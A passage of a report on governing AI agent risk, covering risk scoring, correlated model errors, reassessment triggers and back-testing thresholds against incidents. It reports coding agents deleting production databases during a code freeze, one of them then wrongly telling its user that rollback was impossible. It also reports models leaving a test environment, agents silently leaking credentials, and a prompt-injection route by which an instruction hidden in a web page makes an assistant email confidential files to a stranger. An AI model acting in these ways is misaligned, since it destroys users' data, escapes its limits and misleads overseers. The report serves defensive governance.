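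The assumption of 10 severe risks per system matters a great deal. The fact checker's filter removes 29 risks, none of which scores above 3 for impact. Forty such systems would produce a low, steady rate of moderate incidents, which may be expensive but wouldn't be ruinous. An organisation should therefore begin by counting how many of its accepted risks score 4 or 5 for impact.

Dividing risks too finely in the register can also hide their total. Khoo and colleagues have separate entries for prompt injection through websites, through files and through a computer's screen. Suppose an agent has a 0.8% chance per year of a severe attack by each route. Each entry scores (5, 1), which requires no action under the retailer's grid. A single entry for all prompt injection would have a chance of about 2.4% and score (5, 2), which the retailer has to act on. Anyone comparing a risk with the threshold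 should first add up the entries that lead to the same harm.

### When the failures aren't independent

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is rarely true because agents in the same organisation often share a model, a tool or a set of credentials.

Correlation makes little difference to the 0.013% figure. The chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the risks are related, so 400 risks at 0.0125% each can't exceed 5% in total. But correlation does affect how much can go wrong at once. Suppose each of the 40 systems has a 1% chance per year of leaking its data. If the leaks are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one leak in a year and practically no chance that all 40 systems leak. If half of each system's risk instead comes from a flaw in a shared model that would expose all of them, the chance of at least one leak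 falls to about 19%, but the chance that all 40 leak in the same year rises to 0.5%. An organisation that tracks only how many years have a leak would think its position had improved.

Correlated errors also weaken controls in which one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim as

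p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. With independent errors, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the written answers of 15 open-weight models, 2.1% would. A team that assumed independence when it scored this risk would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of four.

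Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation ρ are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. This panel was therefore worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the study counted as correct whatever answer most of 100 people had chosen, and it deliberately included items on which people disagree.

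Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions with set answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

There is only weak evidence that buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Using several suppliers still protects against other shared causes of failure, such as an outage or a security breach at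 one of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. An upgrade could therefore make failures rarer but make a larger share of them happen together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

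Even careful estimates based on pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, but a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because the 5.2% represents just 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

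These studies all measured answers to questions. Whether two agents cause incidents in the same month also depends on their permissions and on what attackers send them, so an organization can't copy the correlations directly into its risk register. The correlations are still good evidence against assuming independence, especially for agents that run on the same model.

Shared credentials may be easier to fix than shared models. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, so that a stolen credential exposes one agent instead of forty. Khoo and colleagues' register attaches a similar control to the risks of excessive permissions and privilege escalation. Both risks score 1 on each scale for the research agent, which has no restricted resources, so the filter drops them. Dropping them is sensible for that agent alone, but if it shares a credential with the payroll system,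 an attacker who compromises the research agent can reach payroll.

### Small risks that combine

Minor risks within one system can also combine into a serious one. For example, an assistant might read web pages, open confidential files and send email. If it could only read web pages, an instruction hidden in a page might spoil a summary. If it could only open files, outsiders could neither influence it nor receive anything from it. If it has all three abilities, an instruction hidden in a web page can make it email the files to a stranger.

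Khoo and colleagues mention such "combinatorial risks" among the common residual risks, but each entry in their register starts from a single element of the system. A team also can't check every combination, since the fact checker's 29 dropped risks form 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three. It is more practical to look for agents that take in untrusted content, hold something worth stealing and have a way to send it out, and then remove one of these three conditions if possible.

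Stability Solutions, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, did something similar. It runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. When it built an agent for outsiders to talk to, it gave that agent its own memory and a specially selected dataset, and had employees vet messages from third parties before they reached the agent. But the internal agents select the dataset, so a mistake by one of them could still expose a trade secret.

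Errors can also grow as they pass from one step to the next. IMDA's example is an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much stock or too little. A scorer who looks only at the invented figure might rate its impact as 2, but the impact of the resulting order could be a 4. The impact score should therefore cover the whole chain of actions an error can set off.

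Some failures arise from the interaction between systems. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent does its job, so neither system's assessment is likely to cover the risk of angering a customer who is promised a refund and doesn't get it. IMDA warns that the behaviour of several agents together can't always be predicted by testing each one alone.

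IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It mentions agents of unclear origin and older agents that can't communicate well with newer ones. The more basic problem for accumulated risk is that an organisation can't work out its total risk if it doesn't know how many agents it has. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system, which would also let the organisation remove those it no longer needs.

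### Keeping the total within appetite

The most direct remedy is to divide a risk budget among the systems. If 40 systems equally share a 5% yearly limit on the chance of any failure, each gets 0.125%, which its team could use for one risk or spread over ten. The limit holds even if failures are correlated, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. But teams would have to estimate chances of hundredths of a percent, and a team over its budget could write down a smaller number that no one could prove wrong.

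Budgets work much better for frequent losses that a company can measure. The retailer is willing to lose $200,000 a year through its customer-service agents. If it has five of them, it could allow each $40,000 and see from its accounts within months whether one was losing more than its share.

An organisation can cap the number of accepted risks without estimating their probabilities. It might allow each system no more than three accepted risks with an impact of 5, so that a team with a fourth would have to treat one of them. This stops the list from growing unnoticed, but it doesn't keep the total risk low. With 40 systems, the cap would still permit 120 such risks, and if each had a 1% probability, the chance of at least one event would be 70%. To be sure of staying below 5%, the organisation could accept only five across all its systems. Teams could also get around the cap by merging several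 risks into one entry.

Shared-cause analysis looks for failures that could affect many systems at once. The governance team lists the model, tools, credentials and suppliers behind each accepted risk, then asks what would happen if one of them failed everywhere. The team can then record that failure as a separate risk with its own scores, such as "A new kind of hidden instruction works on the model behind 30 of our agents". This requires an accurate inventory but no estimates of tiny probabilities, and one fix may reduce dozens of risks. It can miss causes nobody thought to list, and it doesn't limit the total risk from unrelated failures.

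GovTech Singapore describes only a portfolio review, in which people look across all systems. It explains in its guide for governance teams that an aggregated view can show which risks are most common and where to invest in more safeguards. If the review includes only relevant risks, it will miss how the dropped ones add up, so the organisation has to keep those on record too. The review also depends on the reviewers' judgement, and they need some limit to compare the total with.

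Shared-cause analysis seems the best place to start, because it addresses the largest simultaneous losses and needs only information that an organisation can get. The governance team could add a yearly portfolio review, in which it reports to the board how many accepted risks have an impact of 5, and use budgets only for losses it can measure. If the total still looks too high, the organisation can run fewer agents, limit the damage each can do, or have the board openly accept more risk.

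### What should reopen an accepted risk

The decision to accept a risk depends on facts that change. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* advises continuous reassessment because new risks arise and existing treatments can become less effective. Rescoring every risk continuously would be impractical, since 40 systems with 35 risks each have 1,400 pairs of scores. An organisation therefore needs specific triggers for reassessment and a way to find the accepted risks that each trigger affects.

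A new tool or permission is the clearest trigger for reopening an accepted risk. If someone gives the fact checker write access to its database, the reason for its low score on deleting tables no longer applies. If each accepted risk has a written reason, the governance team can search for "no write access" and reopen only those risks. The team should also check whether the new tool creates a dangerous combination, such as an agent that already reads confidential files and can now send them out.

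A model upgrade can change many systems on the same day. The new model may resist old attacks better but fail in ways that nobody has tested, so the team should review any risk acceptances that relied on the old model's behaviour. Acceptances that rely on a hard limit, such as a permission the system does not have, usually remain valid. Suppliers sometimes update models themselves, so someone has to watch for changes. In another IMDA case study, the team that builds PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents monitors for model changes and manages the updates, instead of leaving this to users.

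IMDA's list of triggers for a change review covers technical changes, shifts in the business, abnormal performance and new regulation. IMDA recommends a light review for small changes to an agent's prompts, a full governance review for changes to its model or autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. The list doesn't include incidents at other organisations or changes in what attackers can do, either of which can make a decision to accept a risk out of date even when nothing inside the organisation has changed.

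The ARC scale gives a likelihood score of 4 to failures already observed in comparable systems, so a risk that scored 2 because nobody had seen it happen may need a 4 once a competitor reports it. GovTech Singapore tells governance teams to update the framework when new threats emerge, but says only that the changes apply to "all future assessments". An agent assessed last year could keep its old scores indefinitely unless the team also applies the update to existing systems.

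On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally designed for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that they gave a typical attacker no new capability and that the weaknesses being exploited were not new.

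When attacks take less time or skill, a team needs to rescore any risk it accepted because an attack would take too much of either. Risks it accepted because the agent can't reach the data remain about as safe to accept as before. Suppose an attack had a 0.5% chance of succeeding in a year, and attackers make ten times as many equally effective attempts because each one is easier. The yearly chance rises to about 5%. For a loss above $1 million, that moves the risk from a cell where the retailer takes no action to the edge of the board's limit.

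Waiting for reported attacks can also mean acting late. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in attacks had begun in September. An organisation that reopened its risk acceptances only after this second announcement would have done so about two months after attacks began to rise. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* stated that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

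Some changes will not set off any trigger, so each acceptance should also have an expiry date. A year might be reasonable for an internal agent with few permissions, and three months for one that reads content from strangers. At expiry, the person who accepted the risk should confirm that the written reason is still true. If that person has left, someone else should take over the decision so that someone still at the organisation is responsible for it. Sampling accepted risks for scoring errors is a separate check, since a score can be wrong from the start.

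## Testing whether a threshold is too strict or too loose

A relevance threshold can flag a risk that needs no action (a false alarm) or drop a risk that does need action (a miss). A false alarm wastes money and people's time on a control. A miss leaves the organisation, or someone else, exposed to a loss that a worthwhile control would have made less likely.

The cost test gives a rough price for each error. A control that costs $30,000 a year and removes three quarters of the chance of a $400,000 loss pays for itself if the yearly chance of that loss is above 10%. If the true chance is 2%, the control prevents an expected loss of $6,000, so flagging the risk wastes $24,000. If the true chance is 20%, the control would prevent an expected loss of $60,000, so dropping the risk costs a net $30,000. Either error costs almost nothing when the true chance is close to 10%, so a slightly misplaced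 threshold does little harm, and testing should focus on large errors. A false alarm can waste no more than the price of the control, but missing a large enough loss can cost many times that.

Outcomes alone don't show whether a threshold is too strict or too loose. An accepted risk that materialises may still have been reasonable to accept, because any appetite above zero allows some losses. A flagged risk that never materialises may have been prevented by its control. A test therefore has to compare the rule with something else, such as another rule, the team's later worries, past incidents, or the number of losses the appetite allows. It should also show whether a bad result comes from the threshold or from the scores, because moving the threshold only trades missed risks against needless flags, while better scores can reduce both.

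### Changing the rule and changing the scores

The quickest test is to apply several rules to the same scores, then change the scores and apply the rules again. The ARC paper's research agent, Researcher, is a good test case because the paper's 2025 version gives a score and a reason for each of the agent's risks.

The paper's text and appendix give different results for this agent. In the text, Khoo and colleagues list 10 of 38 risks as relevant. Their appendix scores only 28 rows and marks 9 as relevant, and just three of the ten risks from the text are among those nine. The conference version omits the scored table, so its readers can't spot the mismatch. The text most likely refers to an older, longer register. The appendix is the better basis for a test, although it mistakenly scores one risk twice, with an impact of 1 the first time and 2 the second.

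The table applies the paper's own rule and GovTech Singapore's five illustrative rules to the 28 rows. The last two columns show the results when both scores of every risk change by one point, within the limits of the scale.

| Rule | Flagged as scored | All scores one point higher | All scores one point lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's own rule: impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 4 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
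| Conservative stance | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Moderate stance | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Aggressive stance | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Conservative bank | 11 | 21 | 8 |
| Technology startup | 8 | 13 | 0 |

For this agent, the scores affect the number of relevant risks far more than the stance does. Switching from the conservative stance to the aggressive one would remove only one of a company's 9 relevant risks, while keeping the conservative stance but using a more pessimistic scorer would raise the total to 17.

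Moving every score together is a harsh test, since ordinary disagreement pushes some scores up and others down. A milder test is to change one score of one risk at a time and count the risks whose result could flip. Of the 28 risks, 4 could flip under the moderate stance, 6 under the conservative stance and 9 under the aggressive stance. Those 9 include all 8 risks that the rule flags under the aggressive stance, because each has an impact score of exactly 4. A developer using that stance could get any of the 8 unflagged by arguing that its impact is one point lower.

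The three stances agree so closely because only one of the 63 rows in the two examples falls in a cell where they differ. That row is Researcher's risk of producing controversial content, at (3, 4). The nine risks that the appendix marks as relevant have products (impact times likelihood) of 12 or more, and no other risk there scores above 6. The fact-checking example has a similar gap, between 6 and 16. These gaps may be real, but scorers who know the threshold may also first decide whether a risk matters and then choose numbers to match.

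These examples can't show which stance is better. To compare rules, an organisation has to look for risks in the cells they classify differently, such as a severe but unlikely failure at (4, 2) or a moderate one at (3, 3), and ask its directors what they would want done about each.

### Comparing the dropped risks with the worries that remain

In GovTech Singapore's example, the fact-checking team listed the risks it dropped and the risks that still worried it after adding controls. A risk on both lists points to a mistake somewhere. Cascading errors appear on both. The filter dropped them at (3, 2), but they are among the three main residual risks.

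The threshold could be too strict. Lowering the minimum likelihood from 3 to 2 would have caught this risk, but it would also have added three others that scored (3, 2), giving the team 10 relevant risks instead of 6.

But the team's own reasoning suggests that the likelihood score was too low. It gave a likelihood of 2 because the agents could cross-check each other. In the residual assessment, it described the same kind of error as particularly likely for new or complex claims, and warned that cross-validation may not catch false reasoning that looks consistent. That description fits a likelihood of at least 3, and with that score the risk would have met a threshold of at least 3 on both scales. The team also dropped the risk of false facts planted in the knowledge base, which it scored at (3, 2) partly because web sources would provide a cross-check. If the team no longer trusts cross-checking,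 it should rescore that risk too.

Because of the miss, the fact-checking team's plan left out the cardinal control for cascading errors in Khoo and colleagues' register, which is to check every message between agents against a formal schema. The team planned to collect user feedback instead, which reveals errors only after users have seen them.

This test takes almost no effort, but it finds only the problems that somebody notices later. If the same people write both lists, they will probably overlook the same risks in each. The test works better if someone who hasn't seen the filter's results writes the list of residual risks.

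### Applying the rule to past incidents

Back-testing a rule means applying it to failures that have already happened, to see whether it would have flagged them beforehand.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes the failure behind the Vibe Coder example. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. During a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

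Vibe Coder's score for such a deletion is (3, 4), which only the aggressive stance drops. This score assumes that the app stays in a staging environment, but the Replit agent crossed the boundary between development and production. If Vibe Coder could do the same, the impact should be at least 4, and all three stances would flag the risk.

The likelihood score of 4 is also a problem because it is based on the Replit incident itself. A team scoring the risk in June 2025, knowing of no comparable case, might well have given it a 2.

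Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also harmed the company's customers. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the error should have been contained in staging. Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because a single unconfirmed call to the hosting company, Railway, could erase live data and backups together.

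Railway agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

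A third case is an outage of a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, which became public in 2026. The Decoder reports that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem without intervening, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, the interruption lasted about 13 hours and affected one region of mainland China.

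The table shows how the three stances would have treated these cases. The scores are illustrative and are based only on what each team could have known beforehand.

| Incident and prior assumption | Score | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: test data only, no known precedent | (3, 2) | drop | drop | drop |
| Replit: could reach live data, no known precedent | (4, 2) | act | drop | drop |
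| PocketOS: staging only, Replit known | (3, 4) | act | act | drop |
| PocketOS: could reach live data, Replit known | (4, 4) | act | act | act |
| Kiro: limited outage, Replit known | (3, 4) | act | act | drop |

Of the three stances, only the conservative one would have flagged the Replit failure in advance, because it acts on any impact of 4 or more. Even then, the team would have had to see that the agent could reach live data. The technology startup's rule, which needs a likelihood of only 2, would also have flagged the failure if the team had seen this, and the conservative bank's rule would have flagged it whether or not they had. This is fairly good evidence against requiring a likelihood of 3 for severe risks, because likelihood scores based on precedent will be too low for the first failure of any kind.

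The assumption about what the agent can reach changes the result as much as the rule does. That assumption was wrong at Replit and PocketOS, and again when OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It has also been wrong in less famous cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. It classed 158 as confirmed incidents and 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 42% of these 207 involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. A team should therefore lower an impact score for a test environment only if the agent's permissions make it impossible to leave.

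Dropping a risk that later materialises isn't always a miss. Amazon called the outage in the Kiro row "an extremely limited event". A company with a large risk appetite might decide after the same outage that it would accept the risk again, in which case the aggressive stance was right.

Hindsight is the main danger in these tests. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "entirely foreseeable", but only after they had happened. Scorers who know the outcome also tend to score the outcome instead of the risk. The OECD's record of the PocketOS incident mentions significant data loss, while Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the data. An impact score based on the outcome would have fallen after the recovery, though the risk the company had run was the same. Scorers should work from a description that contains only what people knew before the incident. Ideally they should not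 recognise the case, so obscure incidents, like most of those Zhong and colleagues collected, work better.

A back-test on incidents alone is also biased towards strict rules, because a rule that flags everything catches every incident. The organisation can correct for this by adding plausible failures that have not happened and counting how many of them each rule flags.

A team can flag a risk and still apply controls that would not have stopped the failure. At PocketOS, the useful control would have been a narrower token. Khoo and colleagues' register lists limiting tokens to the minimum privileges as a cardinal control, but under the risk of poor access control for tools rather than the risk of deletion. A team that flagged only deletion would have found write restrictions, human approval and file versioning, but not the narrower token. For each incident, a back-test should therefore record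 whether the risk was missing from the register, scored too low, dropped by the rule, or flagged but given the wrong control.

### Counting incidents against the appetite

An organisation whose agents have run for a while can test its threshold against its own losses. It counts the incidents that arose from risks it accepted and compares the count with the number its appetite allows. Banks have done this with trading losses since the 1990s, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

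Each day, a bank's risk model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions, which are days when the loss is larger than the estimate. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green and has no consequences. Five to nine is amber, and the bank has to hold more capital. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor raises the capital requirement further or may forbid the model.

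The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why it uses three zones instead of a single cut-off. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models that are wrong on 3% of days instead of 1%. Moving the cut-off to seven would reduce false rejections to 1.4% but raise false acceptances to 37.5%. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee uses the amber zone for results that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce, and supervisors ask for more information before acting.

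The method works for other sample sizes. Amber starts at the first count for which an accurate model would produce that many exceptions or fewer at least 95% of the time, and red starts at the first count for which that probability is at least 99.99%. Suppose a company has accepted 400 moderate risks, and its appetite allows each a 1% chance of causing an incident per year. It should expect four incidents a year. Amber would start at eight incidents and red at 13. In the amber zone, the company might rescore the risks that materialised and look for a common cause. In the red zone, it should presume that its scores or its threshold are wrong and accept no more risks of that kind until it knows which.

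Even with 400 risks, the test is weak. If each risk really had a 2% chance of occurring, twice what the appetite allows, the company would still have about a 45% chance of finishing the year in the green zone.

With fewer risks, a clean record is weak evidence that incidents are unlikely. Suppose an organisation has accepted 20 similar risks and has seen no incident in three years. That is 60 risk-years, counting each risk watched for one year as one risk-year. By the 3/n rule, the true chance could still be about 5% a year. The retailer leaves severe risks alone only if their chance is below 1%, and confirming that would take 300 risk-years without an incident. Pooling many risks reaches that total sooner, but it only shows that the average chance is low, and a single risk with a 30% yearly chance could easily go unnoticed among 400 others.

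Incident counts for agents are also less reliable than a bank's daily profits and losses, for three reasons.

People don't notice every incident. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 10% of affected users discovered the harm only later and another 8% never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked credentials. The Basel Committee deals with a similar problem by counting any day with missing data as an exception. An organisation could likewise count a month without usable logs as a month with an incident, which would give teams a reason to keep logs.

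People also disagree about what counts as an incident. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon attributed the December outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI". The distinction hardly matters for a relevance criterion, because the register also includes excessive permissions. But a team that is allowed to classify its own incidents as user error can stay in the green zone indefinitely. The organisation should define an incident before it starts counting, and include any harm done through an agent, regardless of who misconfigured it.

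Incidents cluster when agents share a model or a credential, but the Basel probabilities assume that days are independent. One flaw that causes ten failures could therefore put the company in the amber or red zone. Counting causes as well as incidents would distinguish this case from ten unrelated failures.

Including near misses can enlarge the sample, because they are probably more common than real losses and reveal much the same weaknesses. Examples include a deletion that someone undid within minutes and a payment that a bank refused.

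### Signs that a threshold is too strict

Evidence that a threshold is too strict has to come from the work it creates. Counting losses can't reveal the problem, because such a threshold produces few losses.

The share of risks flagged is the easiest figure to get. It is 17% for the fact checker, 32% for Researcher according to the appendix, and 52% for Vibe Coder. No share is correct in itself, but a high share for a simple agent with few permissions suggests that the rule doesn't do much to separate relevant risks from irrelevant ones. Similarly, a scheme that puts none of its example agents in the lowest tier, as with the TrustX profiles, may not distinguish much between agents.

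Exceptions are more informative because they show what people think of individual requirements. Under a comply-or-explain approach, a governance team can count how often it accepts a developer's reason for omitting a control. If it accepts nine requests in ten for the same control, either the control is unnecessary or reviewers are approving requests without reading them. Review delays are also worth measuring, especially for agents with no severe risks, since these benefit least from a long review.

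The most worrying sign is that people go around the process, because the organisation then gets neither the work nor the protection. Staff may use unapproved agents, which a company can look for in expense claims and network logs, or switch off the safeguards of approved ones. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, used to ask permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

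#### When people approve without reading

Many controls in the ARC register require a person's approval, so a lower relevance threshold usually means more approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do object when they are reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

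Anthropic measured how attentive 1,053 paid testers were during coding work by replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

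Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so real users may do better. The results were less alarming in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of 238 requests (40%) for actions that went beyond the task. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks, but neither supports treating human approval as a control that removes most of a risk.

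If the $30,000 control in the cost test is human approval, and approvers stop 13.6% of the dangerous actions instead of 75%, the control pays for itself only above a yearly chance of 55%, rather than 10%.

A threshold that is too strict can let more harm through than a looser one. Suppose a strict rule produces so many approval requests that people refuse only 5% of the dangerous ones, while a looser rule produces few enough that they refuse 17%. The looser rule stops more dangerous actions as long as its requests cover at least 30% of those actions, since 0.05 ÷ 0.17 is about 0.29. This assumes that the number of requests causes the lower refusal rate, though tiredness late in a session may explain part of it.

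Before raising the threshold, a team should check whether a less intrusive control would be enough. Railway's 48-hour delay protects against a mistaken deletion without interrupting anyone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage themselves, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. With controls like these, an organisation can keep a low threshold without exhausting its staff.

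An organisation can also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a harmless but dangerous-looking request among the real ones. It would learn much more from the refusal rate for these requests than it does from the approval rate.

### What a pilot can reveal

Most of these tests need scores, incidents or users, which an organisation lacks when it first sets a threshold. GovTech Singapore therefore recommends a pilot on two or three different systems: a simple internal one, a complex customer-facing one, and one with a new use case. Developers apply the whole framework while the governance team watches and times each step.

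A pilot this small usually reveals problems that affect nearly every system, such as a scale that developers misread, a control that the company's infrastructure can't support, or an assessment that takes three weeks for a meeting scheduler. It is much less likely to reveal rarer problems. If a fault in the criteria affects half of all systems, three pilot systems have an 88% chance of including at least one affected system. If it affects one system in five, the chance is 49%.

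Watching three systems with 30 dropped risks each for three months reveals almost nothing about how often dropped risks materialise. It provides only 22.5 risk-years of observation, and even with no incidents, the average chance of a dropped risk materialising could still be about 13% a year.

The team also needs a way to recognise critical risks that the threshold has missed. One way is to ask people outside each project, before anyone scores it, which failures would worry them most, and then check whether the threshold screens those out. The team can also check a few past incidents and some risks from the disputed cells. It then has many more cases to learn from in a pilot on three systems, without waiting for anything to go wrong.

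Recalibrating the threshold after a pilot is risky because, with only three systems, a team can nearly always find a threshold that gives the workload it hoped for. To guard against this, the team could adjust the threshold on two of the systems and check the result on the third. Before changing the threshold, it should check the scores and the choice of controls, since either can make a sound threshold look too strict. If the team still wants a higher threshold because the workload is too heavy, it is asking for a larger risk appetite. The board should make that decision after seeing a list of the risks that the new threshold would exclude.
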